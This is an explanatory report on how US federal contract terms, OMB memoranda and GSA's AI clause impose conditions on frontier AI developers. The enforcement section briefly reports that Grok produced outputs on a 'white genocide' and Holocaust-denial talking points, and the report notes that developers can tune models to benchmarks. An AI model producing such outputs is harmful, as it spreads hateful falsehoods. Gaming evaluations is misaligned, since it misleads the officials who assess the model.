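# Federal Procurement and Funding Conditions as Leverage over Frontier AI Developers

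## How does the federal government attach conditions to what it buys and funds?

The United States government buys AI from frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. It also funds AI research, and it attaches terms to both kinds of spending. A procurement condition is a duty that a company accepts to win or keep a government contract. Officials can use these conditions to influence how developers build, document and sell their models without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

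The conditions the federal government attaches to its purchases and funding bind only the firms that accept them, whereas a law or regulation binds every developer in its jurisdiction, even one that has never sold anything to a federal agency. President Trump relied on this difference in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration*, 2025) but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order therefore sets two requirements for the language models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which it calls the unbiased AI principles. Presidents rely on the Procurement Act of 1949 for authority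 over purchasing in general, because it lets them set policy for economical and efficient contracting.

### The instruments

The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) sorts federal awards by purpose. An agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. When it mainly wants to support a public purpose authorised by statute, it makes a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does. For example, an agency signs a contract to buy a chatbot for its staff, but would normally give a university a grant to study how chatbots fail. An agency may still decide that a contract suits a particular case better than a grant or cooperative agreement, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB),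 the White House budget office, may exempt a transaction or a whole programme from the chapter.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the executive agencies' common rulebook, which supplies numbered standard clauses. Part 12 of the FAR covers commercial products and services, roughly those that a company already sells to the public, such as a subscription to an existing model.

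The General Services Administration (GSA) keeps standing contracts with vendors, called schedule contracts, so that other agencies can place orders without negotiating each purchase from scratch. FedScoop reported in August 2025 that GSA had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, which state and local governments can also use (*Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). One term in a schedule contract can govern orders from many agencies, so the schedule is an efficient place to put a condition.

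The Department of Defense has a looser instrument as well. Other transaction agreements are legally binding, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, but they sit outside the FAR, and the parties can negotiate matters such as audit rights and intellectual property that the FAR would otherwise settle. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* allows them for prototypes, a category that includes pilots of commercial technology for defence purposes. A deal qualifies in any of four ways:

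- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify it.

Above $100 million the department needs a further written determination, and above $500 million it must also give Congress 30 days' notice. If the department chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype, it can award them the production work without a new competition.

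Prototype agreements impose far fewer duties by default than FAR contracts, and even government audits are partly optional. Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the participants' records. The contracting office can waive that clause if it first explains why to Congress, and the clause does not apply to a firm that gave no government body audit access in the previous year. A developer's duties are mostly those the two sides write into the agreement, so the conditions can be fewer than usual or much more demanding.

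### From executive order to invoice

The unbiased AI principles have gone through most of the steps by which the federal government attaches a condition, and they show how much a condition can change in the process.

A condition starts in a statute or an executive order. An order is quicker to make and easier to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure in the same week that he issued Executive Order 14319, according to Inside Government Contracts. Executive Order 14319 (Federal Register, 2025) directs each agency head to include terms in every new language-model contract that require the model to comply with the order's principles. But agencies must act only to the extent that existing law permits, and OMB may make exceptions for national security systems.

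OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) then required agencies to include contract terms on the principles in every solicitation or order for a language model after 11 December 2025. The requirement is weaker for existing contracts, which agencies "should, to the extent practicable", modify to add the terms before exercising an option to extend. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, models under free open-source licences, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts existing contracts under weak scrutiny.

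These instructions from officials to other officials don't bind vendors until someone writes them into a contract clause. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. GSA's first draft AI clause repeated the principles, and after two public drafts the agency issued its final text on 28 September 2026. Legal 500 reports in *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies to new solicitations from 19 October and covers fewer contracts than the June draft would have. GSA used a class deviation, which is an authorised departure from the acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts. Its formal rulemaking remains a separate process.

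Federal agencies now routinely operate under deviations from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In 2025 the council that writes the FAR posted model deviations for the entire regulation, and nearly every agency adopted them, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The council began issuing formal proposals only in June 2026. By 18 September it had issued eight of the twelve it plans, and in November an OMB official described the rewrite as "in the middle of being completed", as MeriTalk reported in *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). Deviations let a condition take effect in weeks, but a later administration can use them to remove it just as quickly.

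A contracting officer must then put the clause into a solicitation. Under the September proposals, agencies would need a deviation to add a clause that the FAR does not prescribe for commercial purchases, but they could tailor many clauses if they identified the changes (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). An officer may also leave the clause out, by mistake or otherwise. Under the *Christian* doctrine, courts sometimes read a mandatory clause into a contract that omits it, if the clause expresses a deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy (Federal Budget IQ, *Be Prepared Termination for Convenience*). An AI clause a few weeks old seems unlikely to count as deeply ingrained.

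The vendor takes on the duty when it signs the contract. After that, the condition has force only if someone notices a breach and the agency chooses to respond. Vought requires agencies to give staff a way to report model outputs that violate the principles, but agencies largely decide for themselves what to do with the reports.

### What a breach can cost

An agency can end a contract without alleging any breach. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows termination of a commercial contract either for the government's convenience or for cause (called default in other contracts). After a termination for convenience, the agency pays for the share of the work done, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. This power gives an agency leverage even where the contract contains no condition on the point in dispute. Termination for cause is harsher because the agency owes nothing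 for services it has not accepted, and the failure can count against the vendor in later competitions. If the agency cannot prove cause, however, the law treats the termination as one for convenience. Under the order in the Federal Register, a vendor that breaches the unbiased AI principles also pays for decommissioning the model if it does not fix the problem within a reasonable period and the agency terminates the contract.

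An agency can suspend a company while an investigation or legal proceeding is under way, or debar it for a fixed period, generally three years at most. Either step normally bars the company from new awards across the executive branch. The legal test is whether the company is a responsible business partner now, and officials may not exclude a company simply to punish it. An honest disagreement about what a clause means would be a weak ground for exclusion.

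Vendors' largest liabilities come from the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to. The U.S. Code (2010) sets liability at three times the government's damages plus a civil penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised the penalty. Congress raised the damages multiplier from two to three in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FCA Primer* (2011).

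A hypothetical vendor bills an agency $200,000 for a month of access to a model. It states on the invoice that it tested the model as the contract requires, knowing that it skipped the tests. If a court finds that the untested service was worth $150,000, the damages are $50,000, which triples to $150,000. With one penalty at the base rates, the vendor owes $155,000 to $160,000. If the court finds the service worthless, the damages are the full $200,000 and the vendor owes $605,000 to $610,000. For a year of identical invoices at the first valuation, the vendor would owe between $1.86 million and $1.92 million, having billed $2.4 million.

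All this depends on the broken condition being "material", meaning roughly that it would tend to affect the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a duty can be material even if the contract does not label it a condition of payment, and that the label alone does not make it material. The Court also declined to turn the Act into a remedy for "garden-variety breaches of contract", a limit that the law firm Akin Gump stresses in *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court's Decision in Escobar* (2016).

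In OMB's memorandum on the unbiased AI principles, Vought wrote that agencies "should explicitly identify" the relevant requirements as material to payment. The memorandum does not itself declare compliance material, although a commentary on Mondaq (2026) says it does. Even if an agency identifies a requirement as material, its own conduct may count for more. Under *Escobar*, if officials know of a violation and keep paying in full, that is strong evidence that the condition was not material. An agency that collects complaints about a model's outputs and renews the contract anyway therefore weakens its own case. Private whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, and they filed 1,297 such suits in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq.

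### Who has signed

These remedies fall mainly on the company that holds the contract, which is often not the developer. A developer can sell directly, for instance through its own schedule contract. An agency can also get a model through a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, or as part of a software integrator's product built on the model. GSA's internal chatbot, GSAi, gives GSA staff access to several developers' models through one interface.

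Security rules have pushed business towards the cloud route. A cloud service that handles federal data generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses services against common security standards so that each agency need not repeat the full assessment. Authorisation often takes a long time, and FedScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were working around the wait by offering their models through Azure and Amazon. As a side effect, this condition steers agencies towards channels in which the developer may have made no commitments to the government.

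Conditions usually reach subcontractors and suppliers through flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to write the government's conditions into its agreements with them. This works when the prime contractor has bargaining power. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and builds it on a large developer's model. GSA's March 2026 draft would have made that company responsible for the developer's compliance, although its only agreement with the developer was a set of non-negotiable click-through terms. The company would bear the legal risk, and the developer would continue as before. Vought conceded that when an agency buys through a third party, what it can learn or change depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

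A developer with no federal contract can still be liable under the False Claims Act, which also covers those who cause a false claim. This could apply to a developer that gave a reseller documents it knew to be false for use in a federal bid, whereas a developer that declined to provide any documents would only lose the sale.

### Contract-specific and entity-wide conditions

Conditions also differ in how much of a company they cover. A contract-specific condition covers only the product or work sold to the government, while an entity-wide condition covers all of the company's conduct. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 contains both kinds. One part bars contractors from providing certain Chinese telecommunications equipment to the government. The other bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even if that use is unrelated to its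 federal work. The FAR rewrite that Wiley describes keeps both parts.

Ownership rules almost necessarily apply to the whole company. A May 2026 defence proposal would require contractors and subcontractors at any tier to disclose foreign ownership and undergo review on contracts above $5 million (Bradley, *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, 2026). The proposal would generally exempt commercial products and services, which could leave out much of what AI developers sell.

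The unbiased AI principles are contract-specific, since they apply to the model an agency buys. A condition in an AI contract can still affect other customers, depending on how the developer meets it. A developer can give a federal customer its own system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything) or its own content filters without changing any other customer's version. But retraining a frontier model for one buyer is expensive, so a condition that only a change in training could satisfy would probably either alter the product for everyone or lead the developer to turn the contract down.

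## What do the White House budget office's memoranda require of AI vendors?

OMB's memoranda affect vendors only through the contract terms that agencies write to comply with them. OMB (2024) said that M-24-18, the Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI, governed "only agencies' own procurement of AI" and created no obligations for contractors. M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024, covered how agencies used AI. The Trump administration rescinded both on 3 April 2025 and replaced them with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In December 2025 it added M-26-04, on the unbiased AI principles.

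The law journal article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures officials can act on. The three current memoranda fit that description, and most of their structures and procedures are internal to the agencies.

### High-impact uses

M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI systems. It imposes its main safeguards only on "high-impact" uses, meaning those where the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights, health, safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to services such as housing and credit. OMB presumes that fifteen categories qualify, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting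 benefit fraud. The label applies to the use, so the same chatbot can be high-impact in an office that screens benefit claims and exempt from these safeguards in an office that drafts newsletters.

Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, maintain suitable human oversight and take feedback from users and the public. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal.

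Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it. The same officer can waive a practice that would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices.

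This affects vendors only indirectly. If an agency cannot see a system's source code, model or data, OMB directs the agency to test the system from outside, for example by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by sending the vendor evaluation data and receiving the results. A developer can therefore supply a model for a high-impact use without letting the agency inspect the model itself.

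### Terms for buying AI

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), has more provisions that affect vendors. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them.

Much of the guidance concerns vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to switch suppliers. Agencies must include contract terms to guard against it, which can cover knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. An agency that rents access to a frontier model could take its data and custom code elsewhere, but presumably not the model.

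Contracts must also permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency inputs and the resulting outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents. This restriction matters because developers can train on customers' conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which Hickok quotes, lists user-provided information among the model's training data.

The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly. The agency uses its own data for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not be able to see that data, so that it cannot tune the system to the test. The agency may let the vendor run the tests if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough to verify. OMB encourages but does not oblige agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it.

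M-25-22 also makes it policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. OMB set no test for what counts. A model that a US company trained in Texas on data labelled abroad would probably qualify. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the phrase, citing M-25-22, and sets no test either.

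M-25-22 has wide exclusions. It does not apply to national security systems (roughly, those used for intelligence, military and similar work), purchases by intelligence agencies, most AI bought for research, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by choice. It also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To decide whether a product qualifies for this last exclusion, officials consider whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling with AI would probably be excluded, unless staff use it mainly for its AI features.

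### Truth-seeking and neutrality

Executive Order 14319 requires agency heads to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An ideologically neutral model does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

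The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Vought restated the principle in M-26-04 without the example. On its face, his version would apply equally to models slanted in any political direction, though the order remains in force.

Neither document contains a benchmark, passing score or set of test questions that an agency could use to tell a compliant model from a biased one. Trump had told OMB to avoid "over-prescription", to account for technical limitations, and to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. M-26-04 therefore consists mostly of requests for documents, as the title of Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* suggests.

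Every agency that solicits a language model must request at least:

- the acceptable use policy, which is normally the developer's own usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer built and tested the product and what risks it found;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

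A developer that already publishes these has almost nothing new to write, so the minimum matters more for developers that don't. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and published a model card only later.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use justifies it. The enhanced list includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output filters block, and the methods and results of bias evaluations. It also includes any training done outside the United States and any change a developer made to comply with regulations from governments other than the US federal government, including state and foreign governments. A vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose the filters or fine-tuning it added. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid compelling vendors to hand over model weights, the numerical parameters that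 make up a trained model.

M-26-04 is broader than M-25-22 in that it has no exclusion for common commercial products and requires agencies to request information about language models built into other software.

Vought had agencies label these requirements as material in order to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct an identified breach. A vendor would therefore be unlikely to lose its contract over a single slanted answer if it corrected the problem.

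### The agencies' own clauses

The Department of Energy issued its instructions in Acquisition Letter 2026-05 on 8 May 2026, about two months after OMB's 11 March deadline. The letter includes a contract clause that requires considerably more than the memorandum's minimum.

Under the clause, a contractor must run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias. Where feasible, these include "prompt-pair" tests, which compare a model's answers to matched prompts, such as one about each political party. The contractor must check every year that the system still complies and correct material, systematic bias at no extra cost, adjusting the model if necessary. It must give the department advance written notice of material changes to the architecture, training data sources or safety policies that are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of the outputs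 the department uses. On request, it must also describe its red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

If the contractor does not fix a breach by the department's deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular AI functions and record the failure in performance evaluations. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier.

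The letter, however, is narrower in scope than M-26-04. It covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function, and it gives Microsoft Office as an example of a product that may be exempt. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run the national laboratories, because applying the principles to research proved complicated. The department promised further guidance on those contracts.

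HUD, the housing department, has also issued an AI acquisition instruction to implement M-26-04. The Department of Defense's pricing and contracting office did not issue guidance until 20 October 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relies on DefenseScoop's reporting of the memo, describes three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose which transparency requirements apply. The second is solicitation language specifying the documents vendors must supply, and the third is contract language for the statement of work.

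A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk. The guidance treats compliance as material and extends to subcontractors that help provide the AI. John Tenaglia, who issued it, called compliance with the order and M-26-04 mandatory. But he let the department's components tailor the language to the complexity and risk of each purchase and set no department-wide date for using it. Because M-26-04 exempts national security systems, the templates may not cover much of the military's most sensitive AI.

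### Whom the duties bind

| Document | Binds the agency | Binds the vendor's federal product | Reaches the developer's training or general conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Test, assess and monitor high-impact uses; stop those that fall short | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| M-25-22 | Test proposed systems; include contract terms; favour American AI | Portability; access for evaluation; data and intellectual property rights | No training of commercial models on non-public agency data without consent |
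| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Request documents; add terms; give staff a way to report outputs | Truth-seeking and neutrality; documentation | No intentional encoding of partisan judgments that users cannot see; information about training if an agency requests it |
| Energy Department clause | Assess impact before soliciting bids | Bias tests; yearly checks; free correction | Possible retraining; notice of changes to training data or safety policies |
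| Defence guidance | Choose and tailor the templates | Documentation; response within 15 business days | Information about training if officials seek it |

Little of the last column would make a developer train differently. The ban on training with agency data protects only the government's own information. M-26-04's requests about training oblige a vendor to describe what the developer did, but they don't stop the developer from doing it again. The sentence in Executive Order 14319 about what developers may encode is the most likely to change training, because a judgment built in during training would affect every customer, but the developer can keep the judgment by making it readily accessible to the user. The contract terms that the order prescribes apply to "the procured LLM", so a developer could also try to comply with a separate federal version. Energy's clause is the most demanding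 because it includes additional training among the possible corrections, but the two sides must agree on a timeframe, and the contractor may be able to fix the fault by changing the configuration instead.

A footnote on competition in M-25-22 is the only passage that concerns how a company treats its other customers. In it, OMB suggested that agencies could favour vendors that charge uniform public prices, avoid minimum-spend requirements and give downstream businesses equal access on comparable terms. These would be close to entity-wide conditions if an agency insisted on them, but OMB offered them only as possible criteria for comparing bids.

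None of these documents requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. M-25-21 comes closest, because its list of risk factors includes outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions", but the list imposes no duty on vendors. M-25-21 also presumes that using AI to handle hazardous chemicals or biological agents is high-impact, but the resulting safeguards cover only the agency's own use of the model. M-26-04 does not require system cards to include dangerous-capability tests, though a developer may choose to report them there, and an agency that requests the card would then see them.

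Neither M-26-04 nor M-25-21 requires developers to protect their model weights from theft. M-26-04 discourages agencies from demanding weights, and M-25-21 tells agencies to share the weights of custom-developed models across the government, with exceptions for national security and contractual limits. An agency official must authorise any AI system that runs on the agency's behalf, which brings in federal security rules, but those rules do not cover a developer's training cluster.

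The memoranda contain nothing specific about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. M-25-21 requires human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe for high-impact uses. These requirements apply to systems that agencies have deployed, not to a developer's internal use of its own models.

OMB could reply that Congress gave it a narrower job. It issued M-25-21 and M-25-22 under the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which concern how agencies use and buy AI.

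### Self-assessment and enforcement

Hickok's main complaint about M-26-04 is that agencies will judge models on evidence the vendors produce. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and they decide how much detail to put in a model card. She notes that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not mention bias, and that nothing in M-26-04 would oblige an agency to reject it. She adds that the memorandum does not explicitly require vendors to disclose the outside datasets and tools that went into a model.

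The complaint is slightly too strong as a description of the rules. M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, so an agency that buys a language model must still secure the right to evaluate it independently. Agencies may not use that right, however. Hickok quotes the government's statement that, for models contracted through the federal site USAi.gov, it does not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers".

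Her second objection concerns contracts that predate the memorandum. In September 2025 xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok at $0.42 per agency. If no agency modified it, the contract could run until about March 2027, some 15 months into the two years that M-26-04 is in effect. Hickok wants agencies to review all such contracts now and suspend those whose vendors cannot comply. The gap is probably smaller than she suggests, because M-26-04 covers new orders as well as new solicitations. An agency that places a new order under an old contract should therefore have to add the terms.

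The administration argues for light requirements on the grounds that heavier ones had already done harm. In the White House (2025) announcement of the April memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI. Even the adaptable defence templates have drawn similar criticism. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the templates' broad language unevenly, which could deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. A stricter neutrality test would also require officials to decide which views count as neutral, which would raise First Amendment problems.

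Hickok replies that worries about paperwork should not outweigh people's rights and safety. She interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, all of whom wanted independent evaluations and disclosure of risks before purchase. The paperwork objection seems strongest for small resellers, which may be unable to test a model they did not build. It is much weaker for frontier AI developers, which already evaluate their models and could share more of the results with little extra work.

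Agencies have complied unevenly. M-25-21 requires most of them to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and at the start of 2025 the inventories listed 2,133 uses. Hickok reports that the government had published no inventories for the new round by the November 2025 deadline, and that the consolidated inventory was still incomplete in March 2026.

In the best-documented case concerning enforcement, the government did not act. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that buying or deploying Grok violated Executive Order 14319. It cited outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust-denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok,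 the administration imposed none and kept expanding Grok's use, including on a defence platform open to more than 3 million people. She concedes that her evidence is limited because outsiders cannot see how the government versions of these models behave.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an agency ending a contract, withholding payment or charging decommissioning costs under the principles. This is only weak evidence that agencies have never complained, because a fault that a vendor quietly corrected after a notice would probably not become public.

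## What does the General Services Administration's AI clause demand, and how did vendors change it?

Agencies have written contract terms to carry out OMB's memoranda, and GSA's have an unusually wide reach because other agencies order through its schedule. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's supplement to the FAR. GSA published drafts on 6 March and 17 June 2026 and issued the clause on 28 September. Between March and September, it dropped most of its demands about how vendors build and license their models but kept strict control over the government's data.

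### The March draft

GSA first planned to add the clause through a routine update of its schedule contracts, with two weeks for comment and no formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It released the draft after the government's public break with Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). Later in March, it postponed the clause to the following update and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

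The most far-reaching term in GSA's draft was an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. This is an all-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for anything legal, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. The same paragraph barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". For instance, a developer whose policy prohibited tracking individuals could not have used that policy to block an agency's lawful request for an analysis that tracked someone.

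But the vendor did not have to retrain the model or change its weights. Developers enforce their policies partly by training a model to decline certain requests and partly by putting filters and instructions around it. The ban would have covered the filters and instructions. It is less clear how it would have applied to trained refusals, since they also result in the model declining requests.

The ban was also negotiable, because a vendor and an ordering agency could agree to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order. A vendor that wanted to keep its usage policy would therefore have had to persuade each agency separately. The two parties could not revise the unbiased AI principles in this way.

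The draft also prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". It would have overridden a seller's commercial terms, even those the government had already accepted, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026).

| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Clause issued 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
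| Licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | Yes, irrevocable during the contract | GSA narrowed the licence | A licence to use the model; accounts of the clause mention no all-lawful-use wording |
| Ban on refusals based on vendor policy | Yes, without compulsory retraining | Probably dropped with the broad licence | Accounts of the clause mention no ban |
| Foreign components | Prohibited | Preference for models from US-incorporated companies | Preference for systems developed and run in the US; disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
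| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | A duty to ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for its providers' compliance | Four companion clauses for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data while doing specified AI work |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, for confirmed or suspected incidents | 72 hours, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | 72 hours, if the incident affects the contract's model and may affect government data |
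| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, with notice and a chance to fix the fault before termination | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The drafts became stricter before they became more lenient. The March draft only required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. The June draft required them to ensure that their models were truthful and neutral, and expressly prohibited them from adding partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts, according to Mondaq (2026). GSA dropped nearly all of this in September.

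### Which purchases the issued clause covers

The clause applies only if a purchase meets two conditions. The government must be buying a language model, or a system in which language-model functionality is a "material feature", and government data must be "submitted directly to or produced by" the model. For example, a purchase meets both conditions if an agency buys a chatbot and its caseworkers paste files into it.

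GSA made two exceptions to the clause. The first covers a contractor's internal systems, which the government neither buys nor uses. A consultancy that drafts its staffing plans with a chatbot would qualify, even if the chatbot incidentally processes some government data. The second covers commercial products in which the language model is incidental or ancillary, such as a payroll service with a small AI help box. In either case the clause is "self-deleting", meaning it drops out of the contract without an amendment. But the contracting officer can specify otherwise, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

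The clause issued in September may cover more than the June draft in one respect. The June draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products, such as a word processor, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the September clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It would probably now cover an office suite that an agency buys largely for its AI assistant.

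### Government data

Vendors may not use government data to train, fine-tune or improve models for other customers or purposes unless the contract expressly authorises it. This implements a similar restriction in M-25-22. Government data includes what officials type into the model and what it produces in reply. GSA removed metadata and logs from the definition of outputs, but it also added a definition of "government usage context". The term means information that exists because the government used AI and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, a tripling in an agency's questions about one foreign port within a week would plausibly count, even if no single question revealed anything.

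The vendor must keep this data separate from other customers' data and generally store it on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services. The vendor keeps its base model and earlier intellectual property. But if an agency pays for a fine-tuned version, the vendor must reserve that version for the government and delete its weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

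### Accuracy, testing and suspension

The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. A wrong answer is therefore not automatically a breach. A developer that already tests for factual errors and works to reduce them could probably comply without changing how it trains its models.

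The government has a much broader right to test. It can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. This appears to let an agency test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a test that OMB's memoranda do not require. But the clause does not require the agency to run any tests, and it sets no minimum score for models.

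GSA strengthened agencies' right to suspend use of a model. The June draft let an agency suspend use until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, but the issued clause lets it do so "at any time". An agency that dislikes a model's answers can therefore stop using it without first proving that the vendor failed to make reasonable efforts.

Vendors must also provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and intervention, according to MeriTalk. When a system takes intermediate steps, such as searching documents before it answers, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded. The vendor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

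### Notices

The vendor must notify the government:

- within 72 hours of actually knowing about a material violation of the clause;
- within 72 hours of discovering a security incident that affects the model and may affect government data, with daily updates until it is resolved;
- within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias, or degrades performance or truthfulness;
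- 30 days before a material change such as adding or replacing a model;
- within five business days of learning that an outside provider will retire a model.

A reseller may find some of these requirements hard to meet because the developer usually learns of a problem first. The deadline for reporting a violation starts only when the contractor has actual knowledge of it, which protects a reseller that has not been told. For FedRAMP-authorised systems, an existing security report can also satisfy the duty to report incidents if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

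The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to regulating a frontier model's safety. A developer can still loosen the restrictions on a model that an agency uses, but the agency should find out within about a week.

### Foreign influence and open models

GSA replaced the March prohibition on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign government control. Vendors must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements. A developer that adjusted its model to meet European rules would presumably have to disclose the change. The March version also covered changes made to satisfy US state governments or commercial compliance frameworks.

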